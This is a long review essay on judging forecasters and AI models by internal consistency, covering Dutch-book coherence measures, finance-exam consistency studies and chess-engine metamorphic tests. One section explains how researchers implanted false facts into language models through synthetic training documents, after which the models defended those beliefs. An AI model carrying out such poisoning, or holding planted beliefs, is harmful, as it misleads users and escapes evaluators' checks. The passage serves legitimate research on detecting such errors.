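| But | A; B but not A; A or B | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | The product of the first three probabilities equals the fourth |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × (1 − Pr(B)) |

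Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had models write 2,621 more from news articles. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to nearly all questions based on them would be "yes". To balance the answers, GPT-4o varied the details of the questions, for example by changing one about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in the United States. Another model, which had internet access, looked up the outcomes and was wrong less than 5% of the time. A separate set of 900 questions covers events up to 2028.

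GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets. Random combinations would have produced questions linking unrelated topics, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The researchers therefore had a model rate 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check that needed more than one starting question.

The instructions for the model that removed faulty sets include examples. One example pairs two claims about 2050, that at least half of the world's population lives in Asia and that Asia has at least 3 billion residents. The first implies the second only if we assume that the world will still have more than 6 billion people, so the instructions tell the model to reject the pair.

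The forecasters answered each question separately, and most were given 500 sets for each check. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the arbitrage threshold on 58% of negation sets from the forecasting sites, but on only 27% of consequence sets. The lower rate doesn't mean that o1-mini was better at consequence, because that check is easier to pass by chance. Negation requires two numbers to add up to 1, while consequence only requires one number to be no larger than the other, which is true of two random numbers half the time.

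Counts and averages can also rank models differently. On conditional-probability questions drawn from the news, GPT-4o-mini exceeded the threshold in 88% of sets and o1-mini in only 66%, but o1-mini's average violation was slightly larger (0.07 compared with 0.062).

### Testing every rule at once

A forecaster can pass each of these rules and still be incoherent. Suppose three candidates are running for one office and a forecaster gives each a 40% chance of winning. Any two of these forecasts are consistent, but all three can't be right together because they add up to 120%. An evaluator could write an eleventh rule for this case, but other combinations would need more rules.

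A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 makes this unnecessary. Probabilities stated for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, priced at the stated probabilities, that wins in every outcome. If some probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination can win in every outcome. Conversely, if no distribution fits, some combination of bets wins for certain. An evaluator who searches through all possible bets therefore tests every implication of the laws of probability for those events.

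Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, carry out this search with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. They first divide the future into the finest outcomes that the questions can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the amount that the trader stakes on it (negative for a bet against it). The largest guaranteed profit is

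ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite, so this version doesn't need a market maker with moving prices.

In one of their examples, a model predicted a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a unit of each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a unit of the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays a third of a unit, exactly what the trader owes on the bet that was sold. If the return falls outside that range, nobody pays anything. The trader keeps 0.0111 in every case.

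The same number is also the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. In the example, the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent is to raise those for the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lower the one for the wide range by 0.0111, which gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

The largest profit a bet can guarantee per unit staked equals the distance d between the model's answers and the nearest coherent forecast. If that forecast were true, each unit staked would earn at most d on average, so no bet can guarantee more than d. A minimax theorem, which lets one swap the order of "max" and "min" in problems of this kind, proves that some bet guarantees d. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short version of the proof and credits the result to earlier work, including a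 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger.

The measure gives the same profit, 0.05, for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 as for answers of 0.89 and 0.01, although Paleka and colleagues wanted to separate these two cases. It also reflects only the worst contradiction when the events fall into unrelated groups, so a model with one contradiction gets the same score as a model with a hundred unrelated contradictions of the same size.

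Other limits on the bets lead to other distances. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) limits the stake on each question instead of the total, and the profit then equals a weighted sum of the changes to all the answers. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proves that for a broad family of distances, exactly one coherent forecast is nearest. De Finetti's theorem determines which forecasts score zero, but not how to rank the rest.

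Exhaustive tests also become impractical as the number of questions grows. The answers to thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions can combine in more than a billion ways. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large problems. Checking small groups of questions is still feasible, but it gives only a lower limit on the incoherence of the whole collection.

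### Incoherence in forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to 15 language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the researchers gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without its name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events made up of one, two or three of these ranges. They put each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. They collected 365,100 answers, including those from further experiments.

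Most of the detailed work used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that had looked particularly coherent in early trials. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.0021 per unit staked. It was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain this, since the models gave four decimal places, and rounding to that precision could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

That was the best result of the 15 models, and the worst was 0.1994, for Mistral Small 3.2. On an average stock-day, GPT-OSS-120B's answers would have to change by up to about 0.2 percentage points to become coherent, while Mistral's would have to change by up to 20 points. Incoherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes.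 An evaluator with only 100 stock-days can therefore rank models much more confidently by coherence than by accuracy, although the two rankings need not measure the same thing.

Questions with richer logical links revealed more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks to the questions about each stock alone, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's score in the basic test. Adding questions can never lower the measure, so they also compared sets of equal size. Every set had four questions about one stock and four about both. In the "linked" sets, the four joint questions covered every way one of the single-stock events could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint questions belonged to different events, so their probabilities did not have to add up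 to any one event's probability. Profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked sets, and a similar test with two days instead of two stocks found a difference of 0.0021.

GPT-OSS-120B answered these questions one at a time, with no indication of which set each belonged to, so linking the questions didn't make its answers worse. The linked sets exposed contradictions that the dispersed sets missed because no rule connected the answers involved. A model's score depends partly on how closely the evaluator has linked the questions, so scores from different question sets aren't comparable.

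Irrelevant remarks did change the model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, some by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. The effect may occur because the same note accompanied every question, so a model whose forecasts shift towards 70% will give probabilities that are too close to 70% for both an event and its opposite. Some notes might carry real information about the stock, but the resulting probabilities should still be coherent.

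Relevant information had mixed effects. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent. Step-by-step instructions to count those returns and start from the resulting proportions made the answers much less coherent, and so did a news headline about the company.

How the questions were asked mattered even more. When the researchers asked all 14 in a single session, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell almost to zero, to about what rounding would produce. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. The model therefore had high sampling agreement, but its answers to different questions still contradicted each other.

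These results show that the amount of contradiction depends on both the model and how it is questioned. GPT-OSS-120B can look almost perfectly coherent or ten times worse than usual depending on the wording. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that their ranking of the 15 models might change if the questions were asked differently, and that stock returns may not represent other subjects. A fair comparison needs identical questions and prompts, preferably ones that resemble how people will use the models.

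Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can grade yet. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, roughly four times the next-day figure.

### From beliefs to choices and updates

De Finetti's result is one of several representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain rules if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. Andrews argues that these theorems are valuable for testing because of the "if and only if". It means that a test of all the rules catches any contradiction in the answers collected, though a model that passes may still contradict itself when asked new questions. For example, a forecaster who gives two of the three candidates in an election a 40% chance each passes, but fails if it then gives the third anything other than 20%.

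For choices, Andrews uses a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967 about a shopper who divides a budget among several goods at different prices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it passes over the other basket, which would have cost only $8. This suggests that it prefers each basket to the other.

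By Afriat's theorem, a stable set of preferences can explain a series of purchases if and only if the series contains no contradiction of this kind, including contradictions that run through a longer chain of baskets. An evaluator can again measure the amount of contradiction, this time by how much the budgets used in the comparisons must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here they must shrink by 20%, because each rejected basket cost $8 out of a $10 budget.

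Language models have done well on simple versions of this test. Andrews reviews a 2023 experiment by Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, in which GPT-3.5 needed an average reduction of less than 0.3% and was more consistent than human participants. But each choice involved only two goods and the experiment used relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. A later theorem by Echenique and Saito covers beliefs and preferences together, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

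*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to how predictions change with new data. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% probability today and assigns equal probability to good and bad news tomorrow. If its prediction would rise to 70% after good news and fall to 40% after bad news, its average prediction tomorrow would be 55%, so its current 50% is inconsistent with how it updates. A trader who bets at the model's odds both before and after the news could guarantee a profit.

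Reason and colleagues measure such conflicts by comparing the average shift in a model's predictions with how much the shifts vary across possible new evidence. Without this comparison, a model that hardly reacts to evidence would look coherent. They studied approximate statistical models that choose which data to collect next, and found that incoherence often changed the choice. They describe incoherence as "a warning rather than a verdict", and the harm from a changed choice depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

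### What the amount proves about calibration

Evaluators usually measure incoherence to learn something else, such as whether a model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Kato shows that the amount of incoherence doesn't measure how far a model is from being calibrated.

In one of Kato's examples, an event happens half the time. When asked whether it will happen, a predictor always answers 0% or 100% and is always right. When asked whether it will *not* happen, the predictor always answers 50%. Both sets of answers are calibrated, the second because it matches the overall frequency. But the two answers always add up to 50% or 150% rather than 100%. An evaluator who measured miscalibration by the size of these contradictions would judge the predictor to be poorly calibrated, even though it has no calibration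 error on either question.

Evaluators can still use incoherence to prove that a model's calibration error is at least a certain size. Suppose a model's answers to "Will it happen?" average 80%, and so do its answers to "Will it not happen?". The true frequencies must add up to 100%, so the two averages are too high by a total of 60 points, or 30 points per question, whatever the outcomes were. Kato derives the largest error that can be proved this way and finds that it can be much smaller than the average distance from coherence. In another example with an event and its opposite, the average distance is 3/16, but the provable calibration error is 1/16.

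Kato also tested four AI predictors, including a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on two public data sets. One of the eight combinations of predictor and data set failed a preliminary test. For each of the other seven, Kato used the answers alone to prove a minimum calibration error, averaged over the whole set of questions. These minimums ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. The true error could be higher, so a minimum of zero would not be evidence of good calibration.

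## The view that a model can agree with itself and be wrong

Nobody disputes that a set of answers can be consistent and still be false. Sceptics also hold that such errors are common, so passing a consistency check is weak evidence that an answer is true.

### What the rules leave open

A forecaster can pass many consistency checks without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, and fails But, Cond and CondCond. Cond, the rule for conditional probability, requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). This forecaster gives 0.5 for all three, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

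A slightly cleverer forecaster passes all ten checks by treating every basic event as a separate coin toss. It gives 50% to A, 50% to B given A, 25% to "A and B" and 75% to "A or B". It has to interpret "and", "or" and "not" correctly, but it needs no information about the events.

Andrews and Sarkar describe the opposite extreme, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. It gives 100% to every event that would then happen and 0% to every other event. Its forecasts are absurd, but nobody can make a Dutch book against them, because every bet at its prices would break even if all stocks did rise by 150%.

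In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out what an evaluator can rule out without an answer key. Two experts who disagree about a question can't both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, any score is still possible. He also counts the possibilities for one expert who sorts ten items into two types, a and b. Before anyone sees the expert's labels, there are 286 possible combinations of how many items are type a and how many of each type the expert gets right. Suppose the expert labels four items a and six items b. Zero to four of the a labels may be right, and zero to six of the b labels. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 combinations, including a perfect score and a score of zero.

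Some rules exclude much more than others. Richardson and colleagues measure the information in a rule in bits. Negation provides 1 bit, but a rule such as "if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever is a mammal" provides only 0.193 bits, because it forbids just one of the eight combinations in which its three statements can be true or false. Settling all three statements takes 3 bits, which requires a rule that permits only one combination, and an evaluator who could write such a rule would already know the answers.

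Even many informative rules together can fail to determine which answers are true. For example, a model can answer "true" or "false" to ten statements and their ten negations in about a million ways. Requiring opposite answers for each statement and its negation reduces that to 1,024. Only one of the 1,024 is entirely right, and another gets all twenty statements wrong.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines a flip as accepting a false claim and rejecting the true claim paired with it. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 contradicts itself. A model that accepts only the second claim has made a flip, but it accepts one claim and rejects the other, just as a correct model would. The paper proves that two models' answers alone are not enough to determine how many flips the models share. Swapping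 which claim in a pair is true would turn shared flips into shared correct answers without changing the recorded answers.

They also used data sets with known answers to measure how many errors stay hidden in this way. They counted how often two models that had both accepted a false claim had also both accepted the corresponding true claim. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set. They repeated the test with simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, and the range was 5% to 77%. They had trained these classifiers on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers, so more of the remaining errors were flips.

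### Errors that survive rewording

Zhang and colleagues tested how often wrong answers to exam-style questions are consistent. They asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to answer 200 questions from each of four financial question sets. Three sets are multiple-choice, two from different levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams and one from the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, asks for calculations from financial tables.

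Other language models altered each question in up to ten ways and checked the results. They reordered the options, relabelled them, reworded the wrong ones, paraphrased the question, translated it, swapped symmetric conditions, negated it, added true context, added irrelevant text, or repeated it with different instructions for reasoning. Each kind of change produced three variants. The researchers compared the answers to these with the original answer and scored their agreement as

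consistency = 1 − H / log n

where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Four identical answers score 1, and four different answers score 0. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.8 as highly consistent. An observation is one question put through one kind of change, and they collected 23,170 of them.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong | Total | Error rate |
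|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent, so an evaluator who trusted every highly consistent answer would have accepted most of the errors. Consistency was still somewhat informative, because nearly 90% of all observations were highly consistent, and about 90% of the errors would have been too if consistency were unrelated to correctness.

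Failing the test was much more informative than passing it. A pass lowered the chance of error from 8.7% overall to 5.8%, while a failure raised it to 33.7%. Even so, in two thirds of the inconsistent cases the original answer was right and the model had gone wrong on a variant, so discarding every inconsistent answer would have removed about two right answers for each wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the consistent errors, 942 of 1,213, were identical across all the variants. They take this as evidence that the models have a fixed preference for particular wrong answers, but their scoring method guarantees much of the result. If one of four multiple-choice answers differs, the score drops to 0.59, so a score of 0.8 requires all four to be the same. The 942 identical errors exactly match the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets. The other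 271 consistent errors come from FinQA, where they seem to have counted none as identical, perhaps because the same number can appear in different forms.

The results hardly changed when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.6 to 1, which isn't surprising because multiple-choice answers can't score between those values.

The 60% figure doesn't have this problem, but it varied a lot between question sets.

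| Question set | Wrong answers | Highly consistent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The sample is also smaller than it looks. It has only 800 questions, and one that a model misunderstands can appear ten or more times in the data because the researchers repeated the tests with different models writing and checking the variants.

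A more important limit is that nine of the ten changes only test whether the model keeps giving the same answer, so a model that always picks the same wrong option passes. Negation, the only change that called for a different answer, accounts for just 42 of the 1,213 consistent errors. The study therefore doesn't show how many errors would survive checks that link different questions, such as those on conditional probabilities. It also used exam questions with known answers, all from a single field. Counting consistent errors requires known answers, but the results may be different for forecasts for 2035.

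### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass also depends on how hard the questions are. Let e be the overall error rate, s the share of wrong answers that pass and r the share of right answers that pass. The error rate among the answers that pass is then

e × s / (e × s + (1 − e) × r)

In the finance study, e was 0.087, s was 0.60 and r was 0.93, which gives the 5.8% in the table. If a model got half of a harder set of questions wrong while s and r stayed the same, 39% of its passing answers would be wrong. An evaluator who can't grade the answers doesn't know e, and so can't tell whether a passing answer has a 6% or a 39% chance of being wrong.

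*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that strong agreement among GPT-4.1's samples hardly reduced the risk of error on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course put difficult questions to models from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 times each. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, and it was still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

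These are older models, and repeating a question is the weakest kind of check. Ding also found that the models agreed with themselves partly because they favored options in certain positions in the list. Reordering the options could expose this bias, but it wouldn't expose a false fact or bad rule of thumb the model had learned.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) reports a case in which more consistent models made more mistakes. The researchers asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. They compared the results with a collection of clinician-confirmed medical mistakes. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on a test of medical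 knowledge.

The finding is tentative because the study included only ten models. It also depends heavily on one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges that answer. A model that tends to approve whatever it is given can score well on such tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from consistency. Within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes on that concept. The study is better evidence that self-agreement can accompany poor reliability than that self-agreement causes it.

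### Whether a false picture can hold together

The main reply to the sceptics is that false answers are hard to keep consistent across many linked questions. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents and ranks them partly by consistency, applies this argument to forecasts in *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. It says forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if they tell "a coherent story about a world that is not ours". Each forecast has to be defensible on its own, and all of them have to be wrong in a coordinated way. FutureSearch concedes that an agent could answer 50% to everything, but thinks leading agents make individually reasonable forecasts, which rules out such cases. Paleka and colleagues likewise expect a forecaster would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world.

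FutureSearch doesn't rely on the laws of probability alone, because it finds that leading agents rarely fail simple logical checks outright. In one of its examples, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers break no law of probability, but they imply an 88% chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia does invade another European country, which is absurd.

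FutureSearch uses a language model to find and repair such oddities. The model catches some false forecasts that strict rules would miss, but only because it has some information about Russia and Austria. The numbers would be just as coherent if Austria really were the most likely target. A reviewer with less knowledge than the forecaster might not be able to tell an absurd forecast from a surprising but correct one.

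Whether false answers clash also depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a model judges 100 claims and their negations, and gets 10% of each group wrong. If the errors are independent, about 18 pairs should have one wrong answer, which a negation check would catch, and only about one pair should have two. FutureSearch's argument is strongest in this case. But if each error comes from a false belief that affects both answers, ten pairs have two wrong answers and the check catches nothing, even though the model is just as accurate.

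A falsehood that is common in a model's training data could produce errors of the second kind. The model's wrong answers would agree with one another because they would all follow from the same mistake. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something similar by teaching false facts to language models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, had a language model write varied documents set in that world, and trained the model being tested on 40,000 of them, mixed with ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450 °F rather than 350 °F.

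The false fact affected the answers to questions that didn't mention it, such as requests for smart oven code, safety procedures for a commercial bakery and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The researchers ran the same test for 24 false facts, and the models usually answered in line with what they had been taught, except for the most implausible facts.

The trained models also kept asserting most of the false facts when challenged directly. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles made only a slight difference. In another test, a second language model pointed out contradictions caused by the false fact over four turns of conversation. The trained models often countered with supporting details from the invented world. Extra reasoning also helped little in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length.

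How consistent a model's false answers were depended heavily on how it had acquired the false fact. Slocum and colleagues also tried editing individual facts directly inside the network. This often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact but not the rest, the kind of error that related questions should expose. Training on many documents that supported one another produced false answers that were much more consistent.

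These tests imitate ordinary misconceptions imperfectly. The researchers designed the documents to agree with one another, while real training data usually contains corrections as well as mistakes. They also mostly taught one false fact at a time, so the results don't show that a model could have a coherent but false picture of a whole subject.

Models were less consistent about the most implausible facts. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. FutureSearch's reply is therefore more convincing for errors that conflict with much of what a model has learned elsewhere. A plausible mistake about baking temperatures conflicts with very little, so more questions about ovens may only produce more answers that agree with it.

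## Whether people can write checks that expose real errors in a stronger system

Consistency checks cannot detect a false belief that fits everything else a model believes. To expose other errors, an evaluator needs a rule that truly holds and questions on which the model breaks it. Researchers disagree about how often people can supply both for a system stronger than they are. One team reported many faults in the chess engine Stockfish. A second team reran the first team's code and got the same numbers, but concluded that they showed hardly any real faults.

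### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 with reflected boards, exchanged sides and recommended moves, much as Fluri and colleagues tested Leela. They also tested the rule that replacing a piece with a stronger one should never make its owner's position worse. They found violations of every rule.

Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Two evaluations x and y counted as a violation only if the difference |x − y| and the ratio |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) both exceeded set thresholds. The ratio matters because 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns both mean a certain win, while 50 means a slight edge and 150 a comfortable one.

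*Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reran the original code and confirmed the original findings. When the researchers swapped the two sides' pieces, Stockfish's evaluations differed by more than 100 centipawns and a ratio of 0.5 in about 10% of positions. But they doubted that this result reflected how Stockfish performs when people use it. The original positions included random boards, endgames and checkmate puzzles, and Stockfish had searched to a depth of only ten half-moves. Four strong players, two of them grandmasters, told the researchers that a depth of ten is too low for any purpose, and some of them go to 30 for serious analysis.

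The researchers therefore changed the depth, the positions and the engine version. The table gives the average change in the violation rate, in percentage points, across all the tolerances they tried.

| Change | Sides exchanged | Board reflected left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search, original positions | +6.9 | −1.9 |
| Deeper search, only positions from real games | −7.7 | −6.9 |
| Stockfish 16 instead of 15, original positions and depth | −3.7 | −0.9 |

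Deeper search reduced the contradictions only on positions from real games, although Martin and colleagues had expected it to reduce them everywhere. On the original positions it didn't help, and for exchanged sides it made contradictions more common. The team then collected 21,000 more positions from games on the website Lichess, by players ranging from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, left-right reflection produced violations in 3.4% of these on average, and in almost none once the tolerance exceeded 30 centipawns.

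Contradictions also appeared and disappeared as the search deepened. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, but the same player ahead by 2.17 pawns after the sides were swapped. The two evaluations had agreed, within a medium tolerance, at every depth from 12 to 19. They disagreed again at 22 and 24, then agreed from 25 to 30. For each of 200 real positions, the researchers found a depth after which no further violation appeared, though they stopped each search after 15 minutes.

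### What the source code explained

Stockfish can't search every continuation. It skips lines that look worse than one it has already found, and it uses rough estimates to choose which lines to search more deeply. The lines it searches therefore depend partly on the order in which it tries the moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so Stockfish searches the original and reflected positions differently.

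To test this explanation, Martin and colleagues edited the engine to consider corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. At depth 10, with the sides exchanged, this removed 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% on Lichess positions. At depth 20 it removed only 10% and 5% respectively, although it reduced about half of the differences to less than 0.4 of a pawn.

Most of the large differences at depth 20 arose because Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board and missed it on the other. This happened in about 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions. Matching the move order fixed roughly half of these cases. The researchers couldn't explain the rest, about 2% of random positions and 0.2% of Lichess positions, though in the ones they looked at, one side was usually winning easily.

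They concluded that the contradictions are "a feature, not a bug" and that the method is not yet effective for finding real faults in Stockfish. Their reasons are partly practical. Testers can't know in advance which search depth will expose a violation, and searching deeper usually removes it. A programmer could keep the move order from changing when the board is reflected, but the engine would run more slowly and play no better.

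The rules still hold. Two mirrored positions have the same value under perfect play, so if Stockfish rates them 0.66 and 2.17, at least one rating is wrong. Martin and colleagues call some violations at depth 10 "false", but they show that these errors come from a short search rather than a mistake in the code. A programmer looking for bugs can ignore such an error, but a player who relies on the rating can't, unless there is time for a longer search.

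### How the Leela results compare

Some of these objections apply to the Leela experiment, but less strongly. Of Fluri and colleagues' four checks, only the one on rotated boards used random positions, though Leela showed large gaps most often on that check. Leela was almost certainly superhuman at the search setting they used, whereas Martin and colleagues say that nobody knows how strong Stockfish is at a depth of ten.

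To test Stockfish, Fluri and colleagues adjusted its search until it scored about evenly against Leela in matches of at least 1,000 games. With its neural network on, Stockfish needed to examine about 81,000 positions per search. When they exchanged the sides, Stockfish's evaluations differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.9% of positions, compared with under 0.01% for Leela. Stockfish's gaps look larger because it reports a certain win once its confidence is high enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate, so the result doesn't make Leela the more reliable engine.

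Both studies suggest that the amount of search strongly affects consistency. With its neural network switched off, Stockfish evaluates positions using handwritten formulas. In that setting, when it could examine 4.1 million positions, its evaluations of a board and the rotated or reflected version differed by more than 0.5 in 0.4% of cases. When Fluri and colleagues cut its search to 81,000 positions, the figure rose to 6.9%.

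Move order can't explain all of Leela's contradictions, however. With a single node, the evaluation comes from the neural network without any search, and it still changed by more than 0.5 after 3.2% of recommended moves. Longer searches correct many of the network's errors, but not all. With eight times as much search, gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03% of positions.

The Leela results therefore still support the claim that a beginner can catch a superhuman player in an error. They give little reason to expect that such checks will help engineers improve the player, since nobody used the contradictions to make either engine stronger. Martin and colleagues could at least edit one function in Stockfish and see the differences disappear. Even that kind of diagnosis isn't feasible with language models, where the cause of a violation may lie somewhere in billions of parameters, as Terragni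 (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable*.

### Rules that fail in language

The rules of chess guarantee that a mirrored position is equivalent to the original, but nothing guarantees that two sentences mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues screened their paraphrases by hand, yet one published set contains two questions with different meanings. One asks whether fighting between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and the other asks about at least 100 "casualties", a word that often includes the wounded. A careful forecaster should give the second question a higher probability, and the check would count the difference as inconsistency.

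A negation check can also be wrong if its two statements aren't exact opposites. "A Republican will win the presidency" and "a Democrat will win the presidency" can both be false, because a third candidate could win. Forecasts of 49% for each would fail a check that they add up to 100%, but they are coherent if somebody else has a 2% chance. Two forecasts of 60% would still be incoherent, because both parties can't win. The rules for resolving a question can cause the same problem. If two opposite questions both resolve to "no" unless a newspaper reports the result, then both resolve to "no" when no newspaper reports it.

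Whether a rule holds also depends on the task. In Cho and colleagues' catalogue of 191 rules, changing the tense of a text should leave its sentiment the same, but changing the tense of a question should change the answer. The role assigned to the model matters too. A model that argues for bail as a defence lawyer and against it as a prosecutor has followed its instructions both times, and its arguments don't show that it would contradict itself as a judge. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by altering only the text the model had to process, not the instructions.

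Even when a pair of questions is valid, the evaluator has to decide whether the two written answers agree. Cho and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two texts are. Terragni, who worked on the same study, says this score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". An error in the score can create a false violation or hide a real one.

Invalid pairs cause a larger share of the reported violations as models improve. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 pairs of paraphrases, and in 200 of them the rewording changed the event enough for a good forecaster to give different answers. A weak model contradicts itself on 10% of the 9,800 valid pairs, which gives 980 real violations and 200 false ones, so 83% of the reports are real. On the same pairs, a much better model contradicts itself on 0.5% of the valid ones. That gives 49 real violations among 249 reports, or 20%, and the other 200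 reports come from the evaluator's own mistakes.

Fluri and colleagues expect that, as faults become rarer, evaluators may need to accept looser rules to find any. People or trustworthy models would then have to vet the violations, which would be most of the work, judging by the figures above.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, two different forecasts can both be right. Suppose depositors trust a model's forecasts about their bank. If the model puts the chance of failure below 30%, they leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw, and the bank has a 90% chance of failing.

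A published forecast of 5% would be correct because it keeps the depositors calm, and one of 90% would be correct because it starts a run. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because the depositors would stay and the real chance would be 5%. This bank therefore has two fixed points, 5% and 90%, which are forecasts that remain accurate after people have reacted to them.

Suppose an evaluator asks two copies of the model about the bank in different words, and one answers 5% while the other answers 90%. The paraphrase check shows a gap of 85 points, although either forecast would have been accurate if it had been the one published. The negation check can fail in the same way. If one copy gives a 5% chance that the bank will fail and another gives a 10% chance that it will survive, the two add up to 15% instead of 100%, but each forecast matches one of the two fixed points.

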